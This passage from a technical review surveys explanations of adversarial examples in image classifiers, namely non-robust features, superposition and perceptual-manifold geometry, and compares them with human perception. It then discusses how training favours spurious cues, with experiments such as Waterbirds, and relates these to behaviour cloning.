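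Bugs also behave differently when the image changes. The researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial images. Images from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label 95% of the time, but 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the right label.

A training method called sharpness-aware minimisation further separates the two causes. It trains the network towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. This reduced the share of bugs among successful one-level attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under those attacks from 66.5% to 79.1%. But disturbing the features that the networks shared still took a change of Euclidean length 0.38, the same as after ordinary training, whereas adversarial training raised that length to 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore reduced bugs without making the network's features more robust,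 which would be hard to explain if bugs and non-robust features had the same cause.

The score would wrongly count an attack on a useful cue as a bug if only the attacked network had learned that cue. The researchers expect a continuous range between bugs and features.

### Are non-robust features useful outside supervised learning?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* accepts that non-robust features help classifiers but disputes that they carry much information about images in general. The researchers trained networks on images rebuilt to contain only robust or only non-robust features. They used four training methods: predicting labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got with the original images.

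On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, non-robust features kept 64.5% when the network learned from labels and 14.1% when it learned by removing noise. The paper compares non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

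This comparison is overstated, because nobody planted the patterns and they predict the classes of unaltered photographs. The rebuilt images also came from a network trained on labels, which favours features suited to supervised learning. Even if the objection holds, it matters little for behaviour cloning, because behaviour cloning is supervised and non-robust features do well in supervised training.

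The 2023 paper also found that networks trained on the "robust" dataset lost most of their robustness under stronger attacks, which casts more doubt on the 2019 experiments than its first finding. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found the same problem. At 8 levels, an adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate, while a network trained on images rebuilt from its features was 2.0% accurate. The 2023 paper concludes that robust features alone may not make a network robust. The 2026 paper instead concludes that the rebuilding process left non-robust features in the images and the new network learned to use them, since only 9.6% of the successful attacks at that size scored as bugs. This explanation reconciles the result with the feature account, but it also means that nobody has yet tested a network trained on robust features alone.

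### Interference between stored features

Another explanation concerns how networks store features, robust or not. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of the list is the layer's dimension. Many researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, their directions must overlap, and activating one feature gives a weak false reading on others. This kind of storage is called superposition, and the false readings are called interference.

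If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, then the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

where ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ measures the overlap between the two directions and is zero at a right angle.

Suppose feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary image might activate three of those at a strength of 1, adding 0.3 to the network's reading of feature j, and the network can cancel an error of that size by subtracting a constant. If an attacker can change the strength of every feature by 0.2, raising the other 50 also raises the reading for feature j, which moves by 0.2 + 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.2 instead of the 0.2 it would move without overlap. The change would look like noise because most of the features involved are unrelated to feature j.

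Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Features that are rarely active together rarely interfere, so training packs in more of them. The researchers increased superposition by making features rarer across 30 networks, and the networks generally became more vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making networks robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one pair of networks that the researchers examined closely, the non-robust network had twice the average interference of the robust one.

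Reconstruction has no classes, so it cannot show whether an attack changes a network's answer while the right answer stays the same. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification task that can show this. The input has one group of numbers for each class, and the right answer is the class whose group has the largest total. After each attack, the researchers could add up the groups again to check whether the right answer had changed.

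When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the prediction also altered the right answer. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone does not explain this fall, since a network with ten classes and five dimensions was still 87.2% accurate.

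The researchers could also predict what an attack would look like. To move an input from class j to class k, the most efficient change δ is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Ordinary attacks found almost the same changes without access to the formula. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction.

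Interference may also explain why adversarial examples transfer. When the input numbers varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had a fixed pattern of features occurring together, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. Transfer therefore doesn't prove that an attack uses a non-robust feature. The previous experiments may also have undercounted bugs, because they would have counted an attack on interference shared by all five networks as an attack on features.

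### Evidence from real image classifiers

The evidence for superposition as an explanation is weaker outside toy models. Gorton and Lewis could not adjust superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which would be expected if those classifiers stored fewer overlapping features. In the last stage of the classifier, strong attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Both results are consistent with the interference account, but neither shows how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

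Stevinson and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of CIFAR-10 classifiers and varied its width. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship", as expected from the overlaps in that layer. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

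Widening this layer hardly made the classifiers more robust. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% at the narrowest width and 13.8% at the widest, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues use these numbers to argue that vulnerability is not simply a loss of capacity. The results also suggest that widening the last layer to remove interference leaves most of the vulnerability in place, although earlier layers may have interference of their own. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

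### Which features does adversarial training drop?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) linked superposition to non-robust features. The study used the same kind of reconstruction network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6.0 to stand for robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to stand for non-robust ones. At all four levels of rarity that Elimadi tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features. Ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves the network with fewer features to store.

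The experiment's design makes the match less surprising. The attacks had a length of about 1 or more, at least five times the largest value a faint feature could take, so they could erase or reverse any faint feature. Dropping a faint feature adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with 36 for a strong one. Because the task had no labels, Elimadi could not apply the 2019 definition, so "non-robust" could only mean faint.

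In toy models, researchers can choose the features in advance and measure every overlap, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained image classifier. A cue in such a classifier may also be fragile even if it isn't faint. Elimadi's result shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding features, but this has not yet been tested in full-sized networks.

### The range of images a network accepts

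Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain adversarial examples geometrically in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A small colour image with 3,072 pixel values is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The researchers define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. If the manifold for cats fills nearly the whole space, every image lies close to one that the network would confidently call a cat.

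To sample the set, they began with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence passed 0.9. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and it gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

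| Estimate on CIFAR-10 | Photographs of one class | Ordinary network | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 250 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 | at least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues summarise the gap as 3,060 dimensions against roughly 20, which takes one number from each row, but the gap is very large on either measure. They found a similar gap on ImageNet and in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters produced a set about as large as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

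A simplified model explains why dimension matters for distance. Suppose the accepted set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the set is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term comes from directions in which the set has no extent. There, an image can't get any closer by moving along the set, and each direction adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, this term is about 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. In the researchers' simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

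A squared distance of 50 is still much larger than a typical attack produces. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels out of 255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid model therefore shows why distance shrinks as dimension rises, but does not by itself predict changes too small for people to notice.

The researchers tested the idea on 18 networks of varying robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest. People could recognise a few of the images sampled from the most robust networks, including a deer, a dog and a horse. These came from the classes with the lowest dimensions, and nearly all other samples looked like noise.

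The correlation has at least two complications. First, robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many real photographs from a robust network's accepted set, and some of the fall in dimension may reflect lower confidence. Second, one of the networks was 43% accurate under attack although its accepted sets still had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, so a network can evidently become much more robust while these sets remain very large.

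### Is the comparison with human perception fair?

People recognise cats in line drawings, cartoons, photographic negatives and speckled pictures as well as in photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did not sample this wider set of images, so their figures of 10 and 20 describe a collection of photographs rather than human perception.

The human set must have a higher dimension, but how much higher depends on the measure. Faint speckle can vary independently at every pixel without hiding the cat, and strictly, this alone gives the human set all 3,072 dimensions. But faint speckle adds little variance, so it would hardly raise the participation ratio. Drawings and negatives might raise it more.

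The result also depends on where the search starts. Random noise already varies in every direction. For an ordinary network, the search needed only a small change to reach 0.9 confidence, so the finished images kept most of the noise's variation. The figure of 3,060 is therefore partly a result of starting from noise, and a search that began with photographs could give a lower one. The distance result depends less on the starting point. When the researchers started from photographs of other classes and searched for the nearest "truck", the distances were slightly shorter than from noise.

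An ordinary network is still more than 90% confident that some images of static are cats, while people see only static, and the argument depends on this difference. Some of the network's confidence may arise because CIFAR-10 networks cannot answer "none of these", but CLIP's errors with a meaningless description do not depend on a fixed list of classes. A fairer comparison would show people the sampled images, along with drawings and distorted photographs, and ask how confident they were in each label.

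### Which explanations are compatible?

A network can have both bugs and non-robust features, and the experiments with different attack sizes suggest that this happens. The relabelling test can distinguish them because a new network learns the right classes from changes that contain useful features, but not from changes that exploit bugs.

Superposition is compatible with both, since it concerns how a network stores regularities in the data, including non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes activate interfering combinations of useful features, which would explain why new networks can learn from these changes. Running the relabelling test on the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, where the interference is known exactly, would show whether new networks can learn the right classes from shared interference.

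The two accounts differ over what makes a cue fragile. If interference is the main reason, the same cue should become robust when a network stores it at a right angle to the directions that decide the class. To test this, researchers would have to reduce superposition throughout a real classifier without changing which cues it uses. Superposition would be the main cause if attacks then needed much larger changes to the input, while the cues themselves would be the better explanation if attacks succeeded as easily as before. Widening one layer tested this only partially.

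The explanation from high-dimensional geometry describes a result that any of the other causes could produce, since each would bring images of one class close to the set a network accepts as another. Salvatore and colleagues make the stronger claim that networks cannot become robust unless these sets shrink. They argue that the feature account does not explain why robust networks have smaller sets. This objection is reasonable because a network that only ignored faint patterns would accept a cat with any faint pattern added, and its set would stay large. But none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have smaller sets. A more direct test would train a network to reject noise, without adversarial training, until its sets were as small as those of robust networks. If small attacks still fooled it, low dimension would be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

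## Which features people use, and what adversarial training changes

People seem to make some use of non-robust features, even though changes they don't notice can reverse these features. In experiments, adversarial changes affect people's judgement slightly more than meaningless patterns of the same strength do, and in the direction expected from the attack.

### Glimpses of altered photographs

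In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by flashes of a random pattern that cut visual processing short. Participants then pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

The researchers couldn't attack a brain directly, so they attacked ten image classifiers at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They gave some classifiers a first layer that blurred the image away from its centre, as the eye does. The attack altered colour values by up to 32 of 255 levels. People could see changes this large, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the object.

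Any visible pattern might cause extra mistakes at such speed. As a control, the researchers turned each pattern upside down before adding it, which kept its strength the same but almost eliminated its effect on two test networks. Most participants did worse with the pattern the right way up: 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

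The pattern might have caused these errors by covering useful parts of the animal, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the effect. When people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, they still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls.

That explanation can't easily account for another result from 2018. In some trials, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, participants choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that had been altered so that networks classified it as a dog. In all three groups of images, participants chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the alterations contained some information about that class that people could use.

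### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues also removed the time limit and made the changes to the images much smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, say of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. People's choices changed with the question, which would not have happened if they had simply preferred the sharper copy.

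The effect on people was small. With changes of at most 2 levels per colour value, people made the choice the attack predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the changes made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials, so its bias, measured from 50%, was roughly 18 times as large. Larger changes, up to 16 levels, increased the human bias, but people asked to name the object in a single altered picture still made few errors.

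A further experiment suggests that people respond to the part of the signal related to the shapes and edges of objects. Participants compared changes made with two kinds of network and preferred those from the kind that relied somewhat more on shape. These changes also followed the edges of objects more closely. This is consistent with the suggestion by Springer and colleagues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns people can recognise.

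Forced choices can also exaggerate the similarity between people and networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to images, even ones that looked like television static. However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell almost to chance once researchers controlled the choice of images and the answers on offer. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This criticism applies less to the experiment with two copies, because both came from the same photograph.

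### Images that match only inside the network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the opposite of adversarial examples: images that a network processes alike but people see as different. They made them as follows:

1. They put a photograph through a trained network and recorded the activations at one stage.
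2. They started a new image from random noise.
3. They adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage.

All later stages then match too, so the network gives both images the same label. The researchers call the new image a model metamer, after physically different colours that look identical to people. A metamer shows what information the network has discarded by that stage. If the network discards only what people also ignore when they recognise objects, the metamer of a dog should still look like a dog. Matching a stage is a stricter condition than the one used for the perceptual manifolds described earlier, which required only a confident label.

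In each experiment, about 20 people sorted metamers and ordinary photographs into 16 categories. Metamers from a network's early stages were easy to recognise. Those from the last stages looked like noise, and people's accuracy was close to the 6% expected from guessing. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first experiments. The result was similar for speech-recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

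Metamers were still hard for people to recognise when the networks were trained without labels, or on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and how well they did was a good predictor of how well people did. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to each network.

### What adversarial training does to features

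Adversarial training runs an attack inside every training step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a common recipe for CIFAR-10. The program adds a small random change to an image, then adjusts the image ten times in the direction that raises the loss. Each adjustment moves a colour value by 2 levels, and the program limits the total change to 8. It then updates the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, which penalises reliance on features that the attack can reverse. Because of the attack, each step takes about nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

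Adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception in some ways. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from adversarially trained vision networks more often than those from ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the improvement depends on the changes being adversarial. But people still recognised metamers from the late stages of adversarially trained networks less reliably than photographs.

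Attacks on robust networks also affect people more than attacks on standard networks do. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to find small changes to images that strongly altered the category people saw. To fool a robust network, an attack has to alter features the network still uses after adversarial training, and people evidently use some of these features too.

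However, a more robust network doesn't necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and recognisability, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. They also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that people recognised the metamers of one much more often. Adversarial training seems to make features more human-like through something other than the robustness it produces.

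*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by comparing 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Under the usual limits on how much an attack can change each colour value, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons were between networks of similar but not identical design. When only identical designs are compared, the gap on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points.

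### When fine detail misleads

*Natural Jammers* found unmodified photographs that only a robust network classified correctly, and linked some of the ordinary network's errors to fine detail. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether this detail was misleading by itself. They took the detail from a photograph that the ordinary network got wrong and added it to the coarse structure of one that both networks got right. The ordinary network gave the combined image the first photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they recombined the detail with the first photograph's own coarse structure, the wrong label returned in 99.9% of cases. The detail therefore misleads the network almost only when combined with the rest of the image it came from.

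Different networks also fail on different photographs. The failures of two designs typically overlapped by less than 15%, measured as the share of images in either set that appeared in both. Even within one design, the failures of networks adversarially trained at different strengths overlapped by only 40% to 47%. Removing these photographs from a test set would therefore help little, because another network, or the same one given a slightly different crop, would fail on others. A cloned policy that relies on similar detail might make different errors whenever its camera moved slightly.

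Zhang and colleagues used robust networks to identify errors caused by non-robust features, and had no human participants. Their method is reasonable only to the extent that robust networks use the same features people use.

### The remaining gap to people

The usual CIFAR-10 test of robustness allows changes of up to 8 levels per colour value. The best accuracy under attack on this test rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. The most robust network in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

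That network uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after training so that small variations in a feature around its average have no effect. An attacker who knows about the modification can design an attack around it. In a test on a smaller network, such attacks reduced the benefit, but accuracy was still at least 53.56% with the method, compared with 51.56% without it.

People also make mistakes on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 altered images that fooled their network, and the three got about 64% right on average. If people recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be about 90%.

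Many of the people's errors were reasonable, because the attack had changed what the picture showed. The researchers judged that 727 images no longer matched their original labels. Some had become unrecognisable. Others now showed a fairly clear object of the wrong class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The table shows how much these images affect the comparison.

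| | All images | Without the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The best network in Bunzel's comparison scores about 15 percentage points below people on the full test. This gap is a rough estimate, because the human score comes from three people who worked on the study. The comparison also favours people, because the attack targeted the network and nobody knows how people would do against an attack designed for them.

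More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from hundreds of training runs to predict that accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

People also cope with changes that small-perturbation tests leave out. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs with geometric masks over them. The researchers chose a mask that was especially good at fooling some of their networks, but the participants were more than 93% accurate at every level of difficulty.

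### Are robust features human features?

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched an image generator for pictures that two classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

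Each classifier matched a person's answer on 49% to 51% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched that person's on 85% to 87%. The classifiers had to average 50%, because the two in each pair always gave opposite answers and exactly one matched the person's. An individual classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

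Stronger evidence of a general difference comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were not significantly closer to people. The search had selected pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, so agreement on everyday photographs could be much higher.

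Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's outputs only within a small distance of its training images. The loss does not directly constrain where the boundary between two classes lies further away. Behaviour cloning has the same limitation in situations the demonstrator never visited.

Making networks more like brains seems to make them more robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, researchers trained networks to classify images while also matching activity recorded from the human visual system. This increased robustness, and the increase was larger when the recordings came from later stages of visual processing. Making networks more robust less reliably makes them human-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks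 still make different errors from people and may not use human-like features unless researchers train them to.

Robust features therefore overlap with the features people use but are not the same. The grass verge that Pomerleau's network used to steer would probably count as a robust feature, because changing each colour value by 8 levels would not hide it. A driving policy trained adversarially could learn to ignore faint patterns and still steer by the grass.

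## How training comes to favour spurious correlations

The grass that misled Pomerleau's network was a spurious cue, because its correlation with the driver's steering held on the training roads but failed at the bridge. Whether a cue is spurious depends on where people use the system, while whether it is robust depends on how far an attacker may change the input, so a cue can be spurious, robust, both or neither.

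| | Non-robust | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A faint pattern that someone added to the training images of each class | The grass beside the road |
| Not spurious | Faint textures that also predict the class of new photographs | The bend of the road |

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) studies the first case, in which an attacker spoils a dataset by adding imperceptible patterns that match the labels. The patterns are easy to learn, so a network relies on them and fails on ordinary images, which lack them.

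Researchers sometimes use "shortcut" to mean two different things. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), some define a shortcut as a cue that fails outside the training distribution, and others as a cue that is brittle under attack. The difference matters because adversarial training penalises only brittle cues. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of background shortcuts in robot data, cites evidence that adversarial training may even make networks more sensitive to backgrounds.

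*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition. It splits the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and compares what they reveal about the label y:

- in training, P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)
- in deployment, P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

The spurious part therefore adds information during training but not in use. This explains why a network would use a background when the object is hard to make out. It doesn't explain why a network would rely on something like the grass, which adds no information even in training if the bend of the road fully determines the steering.

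### Simple cues and available cues

One explanation is that training favours simple cues. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. Every 0 appeared above a car and every 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image classifiers all learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images did not change the classifiers' outputs, but shuffling the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. The photographs could also be learned, since one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

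The researchers measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. A cue that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, a single cut-off. If the classes alternate in seven bands across the cue's range, the boundary needs six. In one experiment, a single-cut-off cue predicted the class correctly 95% of the time, and many seven-band cues always did. Networks trained on the seven-band cues alone reached 100% accuracy. When the simple cue was also present, they used only that cue and scored about 95%.

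Relying on one simple cue also makes a network easier to attack, because an attacker has to change only that cue. In these experiments, adversarial training made the networks somewhat more robust by leading them to combine several simple cues, but they still ignored the complex ones.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained a classifier on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the two colours were equally reliable, the network relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew larger relative to the square. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even when it was the less reliable cue. This may be one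 reason networks use backgrounds, which often fill more of a picture than the object does.

Some reliance on a second cue is reasonable if it adds information, so Hermann and colleagues measured bias by comparing models with the statistically best classifier. Linear models had little bias. Adding one layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and further layers increased it. Availability can also depend on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose.

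### How one learned cue holds back another

The logarithmic loss gives an advantage to whichever cue a network learns first. If a two-class network assigns probability p to the right answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output score has size 1 − p. At the start of training, p is about 0.5, so the gradient is also about 0.5. If the network then learns the grass cue and p rises to 0.99, the gradient falls to 0.01, and the network has to learn the bend of the road from a signal about one-fiftieth as strong.

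*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and the usual methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising large output scores did, because it stopped the network from becoming so confident based on one cue.

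Gradient starvation can be useful if the dominant cue still works outside the training data, because it makes the network learn fewer weak patterns that may be accidents of the sample.

### Two skews in the training data

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which the core cue is always right and easy to use, while the spurious cue is sometimes wrong. Classifiers still use the spurious cue in these tasks, although neither extra information nor simplicity gives them a reason to. They trace this to two imbalances in the data, which they call skews.

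The geometric skew concerns the size of a classifier's weights. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more images by the core cue, perhaps because a larger sample contains harder images. Small weights on the core cue can separate the minority images, those in which the spurious cue indicates the wrong class, because there are few of them. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious cue for the majority and small weights on the core cue for the minority.

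Let r be the length of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for all the images. If the spurious cue is always +1 or −1, the weight w that the classifier gives it satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6, so switching the background of an image lowers the score for its true class by at least 1.2. The classifier then misclassifies an image that it had got right by a margin of 1. With r = 0.9, the two groups are almost equally hard to separate, and w is at most 0.11.

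The statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the core cue always equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the spurious cue equals it 95% of the time. The smallest-weight classifier ignores the spurious cue, so this example has no geometric skew. But at the start of training every example has about the same gradient, so the first step raises the spurious weight 90% as much as the core weight (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90).

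Later steps correct this very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Under the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the spurious weight settles at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. Reducing the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore takes about 1,600 times as much training.

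An experiment on statistical skew in neural networks started with a set of images in which the spurious cue was right and wrong equally often. A larger set added copies of the images in which the cue was right, until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The copies left the geometry unchanged because they added no new examples to separate, but networks trained on the larger set depended more on the spurious cue. A driver who records the same grassy road ten times may create a similar imbalance.

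### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built what became a standard test of spurious backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, and a network has to label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the sizes of the four training groups:

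| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%, but gets every image in the two minority groups wrong. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the same rule would be right half the time. However, Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their share of the training data when they report average accuracy, which would bring the rule's score back to 95%. They therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst.

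Their ordinary network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on test images averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in the worst group. It had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones. With training stopped early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A network that learned the background first would produce this pattern.

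Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that this majority acted as a second shortcut, alongside the background.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on the background also learn to recognise the birds. They trained networks on versions of the dataset with different backgrounds, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey:

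| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised birds about equally well in images with the background removed, even the one trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds. Their internal features contained the necessary information, but the last layer, which combines those features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

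Pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many birds, gave these networks an advantage. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves, like those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues. The researchers could usually recover the harder cue from a network's internal features, even when its answers ignored that cue. The exception was images that placed a digit, which always matched the class, above a photograph that was much harder to classify. Starvation may therefore prevent a network from learning the core cue properly in extreme cases, but in milder cases the network learns it and gives it too little weight.

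### Reweighting the groups

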